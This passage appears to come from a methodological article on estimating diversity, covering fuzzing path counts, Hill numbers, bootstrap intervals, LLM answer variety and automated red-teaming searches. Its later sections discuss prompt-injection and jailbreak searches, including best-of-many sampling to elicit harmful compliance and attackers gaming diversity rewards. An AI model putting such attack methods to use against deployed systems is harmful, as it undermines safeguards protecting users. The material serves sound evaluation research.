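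In a separate week-long run on libjpeg-turbo, adaptation made the estimated total number of paths too low at first and later too high. Just before the six-hour mark, the discovery curve seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths, but AFL then found many more in a short time. After 12 hours it had found 4,944, and the estimated total was about 6,370. By the end of the week it had found only 5,392, and the estimate had dropped to 5,408.

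The chance of finding a particular error increases during a greybox fuzzing run, which causes *adaptive bias*. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) analyses this bias and proposes two new classes of estimators to deal with it. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier evaluations found estimates of the total systematically too low, and that adaptation may be the reason. The planned test is to run the same fuzzer with and without feedback and compare the estimates.

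They will also test a proposed stopping rule, which is to sample until there are as many doubletons as singletons and then trust the estimate. If all types are equally common, this happens when each has appeared twice on average, and about 14% of types are still unseen. Real types are rarely equally common. Search B already meets the rule, with two singletons and two doubletons, but it could have come from a source with 100 rare types that it had barely sampled.

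Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose a larger test of 12 estimators, including Chao2. They plan to generate 100 programs in which they know what code a fuzzer can reach, and run the fuzzer 100 times on each. They will count an estimator as accurate if its 90% intervals consistently contain the true value. On 32 real programs, where the true value is unknown, they will vary the length of time that counts as one sampling unit, for example from 15 minutes to 60, and check whether the estimates stay about the same. This study and the 2026 one are registered reports, which publish the design before the results, so neither gives error sizes yet.

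### What carries over to attacks on language models

The fuzzing results support short-range predictions more than estimated totals, and the same is probably true of attack searches. The errors are unlikely to be the same size, though, because Böhme's estimates became stable after hours of testing, and AFL produced about 64 million inputs in the first 12 hours of the week-long run. An attack search with 40 successes is more like a fuzzer in its first few minutes, when the errors were largest.

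Böhme also argues that adaptive bias must eventually disappear, because a fuzzer that finds nothing new adds nothing to its stock of inputs and ends up altering the same ones at random. In an attacker trained by reward, the bias may never disappear, because each success can change the model, even if it belongs to a familiar type. The attacker may therefore become more repetitive long after it has stopped finding new types. The mix of types would keep changing, and an estimate based on the whole run would describe an average over different versions of the attacker.

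The labels are also less reliable. A program can record which path an input took, but someone has to judge whether two attacks use the same trick. Counting by run doesn't remove false singletons, because a type that a labeller creates by mistake will usually appear in only one run and raise $Q_1$.

The choice of sampling unit does carry over to attack searches. Researchers can start each search from the same state, record the types found in each run, and repeat the Liyanage team's check by combining runs in pairs. If this changes the estimated total a lot, the estimate isn't reliable. They can also use the first part of every run to predict the rest, and publish the prediction errors.

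### Margins of error

The *bootstrap* is a common way to calculate a margin of error. It draws a random sample from the data with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. The draws should match the way the data arose. If the runs are independent, the bootstrap should draw whole runs and keep all the successes in each one. For a study of many prompts, it should draw whole prompts with all their answers.

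Drawing single outputs can make the margin of error much too narrow. If each answer contains m items with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of an average or a share is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the items were independent. With 41 claims per answer, roughly the number in the study by Wright and colleagues, even a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance five times as large and the correct margin about 2.2 times as wide.

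The ordinary bootstrap also underestimates richness, because it can't draw a type that isn't in the data and can miss some that are. If we redraw 40 successes from B's observed 40, the new samples contain 8.0 types on average and never more than 9. The middle 95% of these counts run from about 6 to 9, so the interval excludes even the Chao1 estimate of 10.

Chao and colleagues avoid this by drawing from a reconstructed source. They reduce the probabilities of the types seen, mostly the rare ones, until they add up to the estimated coverage. They then divide the remaining probability equally among the estimated number of unseen types. For B, this adds one type with a probability of 4.8%. New samples can then contain types that the original sample missed, but no more of them than the estimated number.

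The version for incidence data draws each type separately in each run, so it ignores any tendency of types to appear together. Drawing whole runs preserves that tendency but leaves out unseen types. It also distorts the counts that Chao2 needs. With ten runs, for example, a type found in exactly one of them has only a 39% chance of appearing exactly once in the new sample. Drawing whole runs is the better choice for Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2, which depend little on unseen types. For an estimated total number of types, researchers could report an interval from the reconstructed source and also show how the estimate changes when they leave out each run in turn.

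The bootstrap does not work with very few runs because there are too few ways to resample them. Three runs allow only ten different combinations, three of which consist of a single run drawn three times, and five runs allow 126.

### Shared prompts and training seeds

When two models answer the same prompts, researchers should compare them prompt by prompt. Some prompts allow many kinds of answer and others only a few, and this variation can hide a consistent difference between the models. Suppose that, with equal numbers of answers, one model produces 3, 8, 12 and 17 types on four prompts, and another produces 5, 9, 15 and 19. The second model leads by 2 types on average. If we treat the two sets of results as unrelated, the standard error of that lead is 4.3, so the lead looks like noise. The leads on the individual prompts are 2, 1, 3 and 2, and the standard error calculated from these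 differences is only 0.4.

To keep the pairing in a bootstrap, researchers resample prompts and take both models' answers to each prompt drawn. The resulting margin of error applies to other prompts of the same kind. If the claim concerns only the four prompts tested, they should keep all four in every resample and redraw the answers to each.

Training adds another source of variation. A *training seed* is the number that sets the random choices during training, and the same method with a different seed can produce an attacker with different habits. Ten thousand attacks from one trained attacker are enough to measure that attacker precisely, but they provide very little information about what the method would produce with another seed. Suppose the number of types in a batch has a standard deviation of 2 between seeds and 1 between batches from the same seed. A hundred batches from one seed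 leave a standard error of 2.0 for the method's average. Twenty batches from each of five seeds, the same total, reduce it to 0.9.

Fuzzing campaigns can differ in the same way even without any training. In one of Böhme's ten runs on libjpeg-turbo, the number of paths jumped from about 2,000 to 2,500 after roughly 65 hours, long after the other nine had levelled off. An estimate of the total based on that run alone, stopped after two days, would have been about a fifth too low.

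## Comparing ways of generating text

Researchers who compare models, prompts or sampling settings can send one prompt many times, or send many prompts about the same subject once each. These designs measure different kinds of variety, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Suppose ten prompts ask about the same topic in different words. Model X has one fixed answer for each prompt, and all ten answers are different. Model Y picks at random from ten answers, whatever the prompt. Over all ten prompts, both models give ten equally common answers, so both have a pooled Hill number of 10. If a researcher sends each prompt once, X produces ten types and Y produces 6.5 on average. If the researcher sends one prompt ten times, X produces one type and Y still produces 6.5 on average.

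At order 1, with every prompt weighted equally, the pooled Hill number is the within-prompt diversity times the between-prompt diversity. Within-prompt diversity is the exponential of the average entropy of the answers to a single prompt. Between-prompt diversity is the factor by which pooling the prompts multiplies that number. X's score of 10 is 1 within prompts times 10 between them, and Y's is 10 times 1. Variety within a prompt helps someone who asks a model for another suggestion. The pooled figure matters more for what a whole population will read, because people phrase their questions differently.

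Sending each prompt once can't separate variation between answers to the same prompt from variation between prompts. Two answers per prompt would be enough for a first check, since the researcher could then compare how often two answers match when they share a prompt and when they don't.

### Claims in answers to 200 prompts

Wright and colleagues measured pooled variety in a study first posted in October 2025 and later revised. They took 200 requests that people had written, such as "write me an essay about", and applied each to 155 topics. Thirty topics were general subjects, such as democracy, and the other 125 were people and events from 12 countries. They tested 27 models, released from 2022 to 2025, from OpenAI and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model answered every request once from what it had learned in training and once with *retrieval*, in which software adds passages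 from web pages to the prompt. The researchers then split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped claims that entailed each other.

For each topic, they estimated every system's coverage, took the lowest value as the common level, and rarefied the other systems to it. They then calculated Hill numbers of order 1 and averaged them over the topics. They computed margins of error by resampling whole topics, to avoid treating the 41 or so claims in one answer as independent evidence.

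Diversity rose from one model generation to the next in every family except Qwen. The largest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, and GPT-5's claims were more than five times as diverse as GPT-4o's. The average Hill number was 940 without retrieval, and retrieval added 657 (±34), or about 70%. Diversity fell as model size increased. Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 219 (±44) higher than medium ones, and large models scored 186 (±45) lower than medium ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more, which narrows what they write about a topic, but did not test this.

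These results compare models at equal coverage, with the same prompts, the same sampling settings and a limit of 2,100 tokens per answer. The ratios depend on the choice of equal coverage. At equal numbers of claims, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o would probably be smaller, because 50 and 100 equally common types are hard to tell apart in small samples. The absolute scores also depend on which systems are in the study, because adding a more varied model would lower the common coverage and therefore most of the other systems' scores.

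Answers can still differ in length when coverage is equal. A model that writes 100 words about the Berlin Wall will mostly give the basic facts, while one that writes 1,000 words has room for obscure ones. Rarefying the second model's claims reduces their number but still leaves obscure facts among them. Part of the rise over time could therefore come from longer answers. That would still be a real increase in what users read, but it wouldn't show that newer models know more.

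The benefit of retrieval also depends on the set-up. Wright and colleagues shuffled the relevant passages, so different prompts received different ones. A system that supplied the same few passages every time might gain much less. The gain was also larger for countries with more varied search results, with a correlation of 0.73 across 13 groups of topics.

### Why the figure for web search is a minimum

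As a baseline, Wright and colleagues ran the top 40 Google results for each topic through the same procedure. Search scored 3,110 on average and the best model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, so search was 18.7% more diverse.

The two figures have different coverage. The search results contained so many rare claims that their coverage was often below that of every model. Bringing the models down to that level would have discarded much of their data, so Wright and colleagues set the common level without the search results. They rarefied the search results to the common level when their coverage was above it and otherwise left them unchanged. Hill numbers rise with coverage, so a larger sample of web pages, with coverage matching that of the models, would have scored more than 3,110.

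The 18.7% is a minimum only if the grouping works equally well on both kinds of text. The entailment method sometimes leaves a paraphrase outside the cluster it belongs in. If dozens of web authors word the same fact in more ways than a single model does, search will have more false singletons, which would inflate its score. The pages were also longer than the answers, averaging 12,836 tokens, but their median length was close to the models' limit, so a few very long pages may have supplied many of the rare claims.

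### The same answers scored by similarity

In an appendix, Wright and colleagues rescored their responses using the mean cosine similarity between whole answers, the method used in the *Artificial Hivemind* study below. Search results were still more varied than the models' responses. But the diversity benefits of retrieval and smaller models disappeared, as did most of the rise in diversity over time, except for changes at Gemma 1 and GPT-5. Average similarity fell by 0.2 between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which is hard to interpret, whereas the Hill numbers show a fivefold increase in the effective number of claims.

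The two scores could both be correct. All the answers in a comparison are about the same topic, so their embeddings are similar even when the details differ, and a mean over pairs gives little weight to rare content. The claim-based method finds more differences, but this counts in its favour only if those differences are real. Wright and colleagues checked samples of the clusters against human labels, but there is no human ranking of the models' overall diversity to show which score is more accurate.

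### Ten answers to one prompt

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of answers to the same prompt in *NoveltyBench*. They sent each of 1,100 prompts ten times to each of 20 models and counted the different types of answer. Two answers belonged to the same type if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other, so a story with new names but the same plot did not count as new. The table shows results for two model families, including a utility score that also accounts for quality.

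| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |

Smaller models were generally more varied, as in the study by Wright and colleagues. One study fixed the number of answers to a single prompt and the other fixed the coverage of claims pooled over many prompts, so neither choice alone can explain the shared result.

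The size of the gap depends on how many answers are sampled, in this case ten. If all types were equally common, a model would need about 11 types to average 6.74 distinct types in ten answers, and about 2.5 to average 2.49. The 1B model would then be 4.4 times as diverse as the 70B model, although the counts differ by a factor of only 2.7.

Labelling errors probably also compress the scores. A trained classifier compared each new answer with one member of every existing type. Zhang and colleagues report its accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. If it misjudged a random fifth of all pairs, ten equivalent answers would score about 2 and ten different ones about 5.5. The published scores for all 20 models cover a wider range, from 1.76 to 6.74, so the errors must be somewhat rarer or less random than that. Small differences near either end of the ranking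 still deserve little weight.

### Similarity without a matched baseline

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Different models' answers were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. A mean over pairs has the same expected value at any sample size, so the choice of 50 answers doesn't bias these averages, but interpreting them requires knowing how alike two answers with a similarity of 0.8 are.

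Jiang and colleagues report that answers to different requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but note that this is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer baseline. It uses answers from 43 of the original models and compares pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how the ideas were identified, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often. Much, but not all, of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

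The original study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time, whose answers appeared to form two clusters, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for 50 metaphors each and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23. But 132 answers, mostly from five models, listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers with only one, the effective number was 1.86. Most of the apparent variety came from some models listing several metaphors in one answer, so a study has to state whether its items are answers or ideas within answers.

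*Artificial Hivemind* also reports that the 50 most similar answers to a request, out of 1,250 from 25 models, came from about eight models on average. If the models were indistinguishable, the 50 answers would be a random draw, and the rarefaction formula gives an average of 21.9 models. If the models were completely distinct, all 50 answers would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody knows what number to expect from 25 models that each give varied answers but respond to the same request, so eight is hard to interpret.

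Neither team has a human baseline for these requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the crowd workers' answers. Zhang and colleagues have one for 100 prompts, which eight co-authors each answered once. This compares single answers from eight people with eight answers from one model. They note that one person asked eight times for the best car would probably name the same car each time.

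### Prompting for more variety

Zhang and colleagues also tested four ways of getting eight answers from each of three models. Compared with the standard method of sampling the same prompt repeatedly, rewording the prompt or telling the model to give unique answers increased diversity only slightly. Asking for a different answer each time, with the earlier ones still in the conversation, made the models' answers roughly as diverse as those of the eight people.

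With the last method, the eight answers are not independent, because the model avoids repeating what it has already written. The comparison is still fair for a user who wants eight suggestions. But nearly every answer will be a singleton, so the sample provides no evidence about how many more the model could give. The same is true of an attack search that avoids its earlier successes.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt on 12 topics and 15 models, with 50 answers for every combination. The rewording that increased diversity most told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the *effective rank* of a single model's answers from 17.4 to 28.9 on average, and the effective rank of all models' answers pooled together from 43.7 to 120.2. Like the Vendi score, effective rank is the exponential of an entropy of eigenvalues and can rise with sample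 size. Sample size can't explain the increase here, because it was the same for every wording. Answer length can't explain it either, because the poet wording produced the shortest answers.

When a language model labelled the main idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. But this count excluded answers the labeller could not classify, which made up 20% of the answers to the ordinary prompt and 39% to 45% of the answers to the strongest rewordings. The excluded answers may have contained unusual ideas, in which case the count missed most of what the rewording achieved, or they may just have been obscure, in which case the embedding score counted obscurity as diversity. Reading a sample of them would help to decide between these explanations.

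Changing the sampling method had less effect. Jiang and colleagues tried *min-p* sampling, which excludes words whose probability is too low relative to that of the most likely word. They used a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, but 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about others, particularly since human ratings from min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity.

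### Quality filters

A model that writes random words would score highly on most diversity measures. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, an embedding score ranked an untuned model as more varied than two tuned versions, although very few of the untuned model's programs worked. Raising the temperature tends to inflate diversity scores in the same way. Removing the bad outputs solves this problem but leaves samples of different sizes.

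Researchers can count the distinct valid outputs in a fixed number of attempts, or measure diversity among the valid outputs alone. Suppose 90% of the programs model R writes are valid, and these are spread evenly over 15 types, while 50% of the programs model S writes are valid, and these are spread evenly over 20 types.

| Comparison | Types from R | Types from S |
|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts each | 12.9 | 11.1 |
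| 16 valid programs each | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 200 attempts each | 15.0 | 19.9 |

With 32 attempts each, R's output is more diverse than S's because more of its attempts produce valid programs. S's output is more diverse when the two are compared at 16 valid programs each. S also overtakes R at equal numbers of attempts after about 50, once R has produced nearly all the variety it can.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* used 32 attempts at each of 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two programs counted as the same type if they returned the same results, so no language model had to judge similarity. The study compared models trained to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT) with models that were further trained, after SFT, to produce preferred answers (*preference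 tuning*).

The preference-tuned models scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than the SFT models on distinct valid programs per attempt, but 1.31 standard deviations lower on diversity among valid programs only. Preference tuning made programs more repetitive but also made many more of them valid, and at 32 attempts the gain in validity outweighed the repetition. The result could reverse with more attempts, as it does for R and S.

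To compare valid programs, the study replaced the ratio of distinct programs with a pairwise score, because the ratio falls as the number of valid programs grows. The pairwise formula, as printed, counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. This doesn't affect the comparison among valid programs, but in unfiltered samples it means that failures can raise the score. A model that produced the same valid program in 16 of 32 attempts and failed in the other 16 would score 0.52 out of 1, while one that produced that program in all 32 would score 0.

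With stories, no test can establish validity, so a language model graded both quality and similarity. Effective diversity multiplied the dissimilarity of two stories by the quality of each. These are the scores, in percent, for versions of Llama 3.1 8B that saw no example stories:

| Training | Quality | Diversity ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
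| SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Preference tuning (reinforcement learning, PPO) | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |

The last three versions have similar effective diversity for different reasons. A user who discards weak stories would find more variety in the SFT model, but a user who reads everything would prefer the others because their stories are better written. The paper reports a large and significant advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT in creative writing, but its raw scores don't show one, since the reinforcement-learning version scored higher in four of the nine matched comparisons and lower in five.

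Larger models had slightly higher effective diversity than smaller ones in both code and stories, which differs from the findings of Wright and Zhang. Quality explains at least part of the larger models' advantage, since they produce more usable outputs. The *NoveltyBench* utility score also combines quality and diversity. It gives no credit for repeated answers, and it reduces the weight of each successive answer by 20% because a user may stop reading. Llama 3.2 1B gives the largest number of different answers in the table above but has the lowest utility.

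The programming study also divided the number of distinct valid programs by the number of model parameters and found that small models were the most efficient. This ratio overstates their advantage if a developer plans to use the saved computation to generate more samples, because nine times as many attempts produce fewer than nine times as many distinct programs. A better comparison would give each model the same amount of computation and count the distinct valid programs it generates.

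### Training for more variety

Some training methods aim for variety directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) teaches a model to favour unusual answers that are good enough. The best version used 35.1% more distinct words than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and also scored higher on quality. The gain in distinct words was 15.7% when the method defined "unusual" by word frequency and 2% when a language model judged which answers were unusual. A model can vary its words without varying its ideas. The number of distinct words also rises with the length of the text, so the comparison needs equal numbers of words as well as equal numbers of answers.

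Training data can affect diversity as much as the training method does, and can determine whether preference tuning reduces it. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news. SFT scored 0.46 for semantic diversity, and five kinds of preference tuning scored between 0.21 and 0.41. With added supervised training on news summaries, all six methods scored 0.30 or 0.31. With machine-made labels instead, SFT scored 0.07, while two reinforcement-learning methods scored 0.22 and 0.25.

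## Comparing attack searches

Most attempts in an attack search fail, whereas most answers in a text generation study usually pass the validity filter. The success rate of an attack search therefore largely determines how many successful attacks researchers can sort into types.

### Why success and variety can disagree

Suppose that a fraction r of attempts succeed and that type i makes up a share $p_i$ of the successes. If the attempts are independent, each one has a chance $rp_i$ of producing a success of type i, so the expected number of types after t attempts is

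$$\sum_i\left[1-(1-rp_i)^t\right]$$

A search can find more types by succeeding more often (a higher r) or by spreading its successes more evenly. An attacker rewarded only for success has no reason to spread its successes, and usually returns to what has already worked. Damianakis and Psounis give several examples. In one published attack library, two of seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples the attacker learns from. OpenAI's attacker converged on a narrow class of strategies against a single model. *GPT-Red*, the paper about that attacker, describes training against a varied population of models instead.

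A large set of attacks can still mislead a developer if the attacks are too narrow. Damianakis and Psounis cite a defence whose developers added machine-made attacks built on two templates to its training data. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios but one restricted to a single kind of technique in only 36%, so the general search had missed much of the model's weakness to that technique.

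### Four standards

Whether search A or search B finds more types depends on what the researcher holds equal. The row for equal compute assumes that one of A's attempts uses three times as much compute as one of B's.

| Held equal | Question it answers | Types, A | Types, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (1,000 each) | What will a fixed number of tries find? | 10 | 9 |
| Compute (B's total) | What will a fixed budget find? | 7.0 | 9 |
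| Successes (40 each) | Which batch of attacks is more varied? | 5.9 | 9 |
| Sample coverage (95.2%) | How many times more varied is one source? | 6.1 | 9 |

Comparing searches at **equal attempts** suits a team that can make only a limited number of attempts, for instance because the target blocks an account after too many. A high success rate is an advantage in this comparison, which is why A does better.

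**Equal compute** suits a team that pays for its own hardware. With the budget that buys 1,000 attempts from B, A can make only 333, which yield about 67 successes and 7.0 types. If B's attempts were the expensive ones, B would be limited to about 13 successes and 6.3 types, and A would lead with 10. The ranking can therefore change with the price of an attempt. (These figures come from rarefaction, which treats successes as interchangeable. For a search that learns as it goes, it is better to count what it had actually found when the budget ran out.)

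Comparing searches at **equal successes** or **equal coverage** removes the advantage of a high success rate, but neither method accounts for the number of attempts required. Collecting 40 successes takes about 200 attempts with A and 1,000 with B.

### What a success rate counts

Success rates also need a common standard, because papers use the term for different quantities. In *ASPIRE*, the success rate is the share of individual tests that succeed. Damianakis and Psounis measure the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attempts succeeds, where each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal.

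*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and they must measure those quantities accurately.

Their main example of the first condition is a published comparison between two ways of getting a model to comply with harmful requests, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate drew 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the other method drew a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

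This kind of success rate behaves like richness. Each request counts once, no matter how many attempts succeed on it, so the number of broken requests follows a discovery curve with requests in place of types.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that was judged a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single try, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 tries. The judges differed, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but repetition seems to account for most of the best method's apparent advantage. New methods scored by their best result should therefore have to beat repeated sampling of the unaltered requests.

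The second condition can fail if the requests are not really harmful. In a category of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's policy on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless requests. Separately, a judge's mistakes can make equal success rates look different. If the true success rate is 50% for two models, a judge that is right 80% of the time on both can still report 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it misses more successes on the first and counts more failures as successes on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for every model and attack method.

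Judging errors also distort measured diversity, especially for the search that succeeds least often. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts. About 8 of search A's 200 successes would then be false, compared with about 10 of search B's 40. If the false successes are unlike any real attack, many will become false singletons and inflate B's richness.

Even a valid success rate may be weak evidence about safety. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if an attack procedure succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its success rate can't be used to distinguish them, however high it is.

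### Early measures of variety

Researchers have measured diversity in automated red teaming almost since the field began. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test questions for another, and measured diversity with Self-BLEU. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) rewarded the attacker for novelty, and measured diversity by how much the attacks differed in wording and in their embeddings. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) instead tried to fill every cell of a grid whose axes were the kind of risk and the style of attack. Later in 2024, Beutel and colleagues rewarded attacks for differing in style from earlier attempts, as measured with embeddings.

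Self-BLEU and the number of filled cells both depend on sample size. The cell count is a form of richness, so it can only grow with more attempts, up to the size of the grid.

Diversity measures based on wording are also easy to exploit when used as rewards. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which trained attackers raised their diversity scores by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant opening words. These changes don't increase a count of techniques if the labeller ignores them.

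### Exploring and exploiting

*ASPIRE* shows that an attack search can succeed more often yet find less variety. The system uses two language-model components to propose tests. One explores for new weaknesses, and the other exploits weaknesses that already look promising. Exploiting alone had the higher success rate, 45.5% against 40.0%, but exploring alone found 81 types of attack against 24. A type is a combination of a harmful consequence, a method of manipulation and an environment, such as a mailbox or calendar, where the attacker hides the text. Together, the components reached a 52.4% success rate and found 96 types.

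It is unclear whether unequal sample sizes explain the gap between 81 and 24. *ASPIRE* caps each run at eight rounds, with up to eight tests from each component per round, but these limits don't show how many tests each search actually ran. If both ran the same number, exploiting alone had about 14% more successes, and that larger sample should have helped it.

The discovery curve flattens as successes accumulate, so a random 30% of a search's successes will contain, on average, at least 30% of its types. Since 24 is about 30% of 81, a difference in sample size could explain the whole gap only if exploring had produced more than three times as many successes as exploiting. At the reported success rates, exploring would have needed nearly four times as many tests. That is possible, because the exploiting component worked only from candidates found in an initial survey and may have run out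 of them, but it seems unlikely, so the difference is probably real.

The same reasoning helps interpret *ASPIRE*'s tests of defences. The defence PI-Guard lowered the success rate by about a fifth on both benchmarks and the number of types from 96 to 84, a loss of 12.5%. If the number of tests stayed the same, a fifth fewer successes could explain the whole loss. MELON, another defence, lowered the success rate by only 3% on one benchmark and 19% on the other, but the number of types fell from 96 to 78, or 19%. If both benchmarks had the same number of tests, total successes would have fallen by about 10%, which on average would be too little to explain the loss of types. MELON may therefore have blocked some types almost completely, although repeating the search might give a different count.

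### Diversity scores for distinct weaknesses

*ASPIRE* also reports a normalised entropy and a bias-corrected Gini–Simpson index for methods and consequences. Both use the list of distinct types, so repeated successes of the same type don't count. A method scores highly if it works in many combinations, even if the search rarely uses it.

The bias correction doesn't suit a list of this kind, because it assumes independent draws and a list of distinct types contains no repeats. Suppose that a search has two methods, each of which works in five combinations, and uses one of them for 90% of its successes. Two random successes use different methods 18% of the time. But once the search has found all ten combinations, the corrected index is

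$$1-\frac{5\times4+5\times4}{10\times9}=0.56$$

This is three times the true value for successes and above 0.5, the highest value the index can have with two methods. The score also depends on how long the search runs, because the favoured method's combinations tend to appear first. In a large sample of successes, the same correction would give a value close to 0.18.

Normalised entropy is entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of categories, so readers need to know what the categories are. For the strongest attacking model, the normalised entropy of consequences was 0.903 and the Gini–Simpson index was 0.736. These scores must describe a few broader groups rather than the 43 consequences that *ASPIRE* lists. With 43 categories, a normalised entropy of 0.903 would be equivalent to about 30 equally common consequences, and the Gini–Simpson index would have to be much higher than 0.736.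 If the denominator counts only the categories that each attacker found, an attacker can lower its score by discovering a new kind of consequence.

Converting the Gini–Simpson values to Hill numbers makes the differences easier to read. The four attacking models all used the equivalent of about three equally common methods. For consequences, the effective numbers ranged from 1.9 to 3.8, so the most varied attacker had twice the diversity of the least varied one, although its Gini–Simpson value was only 55% higher. These numbers describe the list of weaknesses each attacker found, not how often it relied on any of them.

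### Techniques found and attempts made

Damianakis and Psounis measure "technique coverage", the share of the 34 techniques in their taxonomy with at least one successful attack. This is richness divided by 34, not sample coverage, so it grows with the number of successes and therefore with the number of attempts.

They tested two versions of their own search, AutoPI. The full version writes an attack for each sub-technique and then reworks the failures, while the seed-only version keeps reworking one known attack. Among its rivals were PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The table compares their results against the model Qwen3.6-35B:

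| Measure | AutoPI, full | AutoPI, seed only | PIMiner | Climbing the Hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken, equal compute | 42.9% | 68.2% | 57.3% | 84.1% |
| Techniques, 100 attempts per scenario | 24 | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| Techniques, equal compute | 31 | At least 20 | At most 22 | At most 21 |
| Techniques, 98 successes each | 22.9 | 14.9 | 20.4 | 16.5 |

The full search broke the fewest scenarios but found the most techniques by all three standards. Its lead over PIMiner ranged from two techniques at equal attempts to at least nine at equal compute, and was 2.5 at equal successes.

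AutoPI's lead at equal compute is so large because each of its attempts used only about 0.6 seconds of a graphics processor's time, while each of PIMiner's used about 14. With the compute AutoPI used for 529 attempts per scenario, PIMiner could make only 32. The published technique counts come from a longer test in which PIMiner made 100 attempts. Cutting that test to 32 attempts could only remove successes, so PIMiner's published count of 22 techniques is its maximum at equal compute.

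For trained attackers, what counts as equal compute also depends on how much of the training compute the researcher includes. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training Climbing the Hill took about 78 hours of processor time. Including a share of that time left enough compute for 41 attempts per scenario, compared with 100 if training was excluded. The fair share depends on who uses the attacker, because a company that reuses it on many models can divide the training compute among them. The attacker broke 84.1% of scenarios with 41 attempts and 87.4% with 100, so the choice made little difference to success in this case.

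The comparison at 98 successes is rarefaction, although Damianakis and Psounis don't use the word. They averaged the number of techniques over 5,000 random subsets of equal size to check whether AutoPI's lead came only from having more successes or from building its attacks out of the same taxonomy later used to score them. Neither *ASPIRE* nor Tava rarefies the successes, and none of the three compares searches at equal sample coverage. The totals in the table aren't enough to calculate coverage, which also depends on how many techniques appeared in only one or two successes. The generated attacks are public, so others could add that comparison.

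### When the ranking changes with sample size

Which search finds more techniques depends on how many successes are compared. With eight successes each on the same benchmark, PIMiner finds 14.3 techniques and the full search finds 10.1. The full search is ahead only from 60 successes onwards. PIMiner puts several techniques into each attack, so its rarefied curve starts at the average number of techniques per attack rather than at one. On a second benchmark with 41 scenarios, those averages were 5.2 for PIMiner and 1.6 for AutoPI. With so few successes, the number of techniques mostly reflects how many each attack combines.

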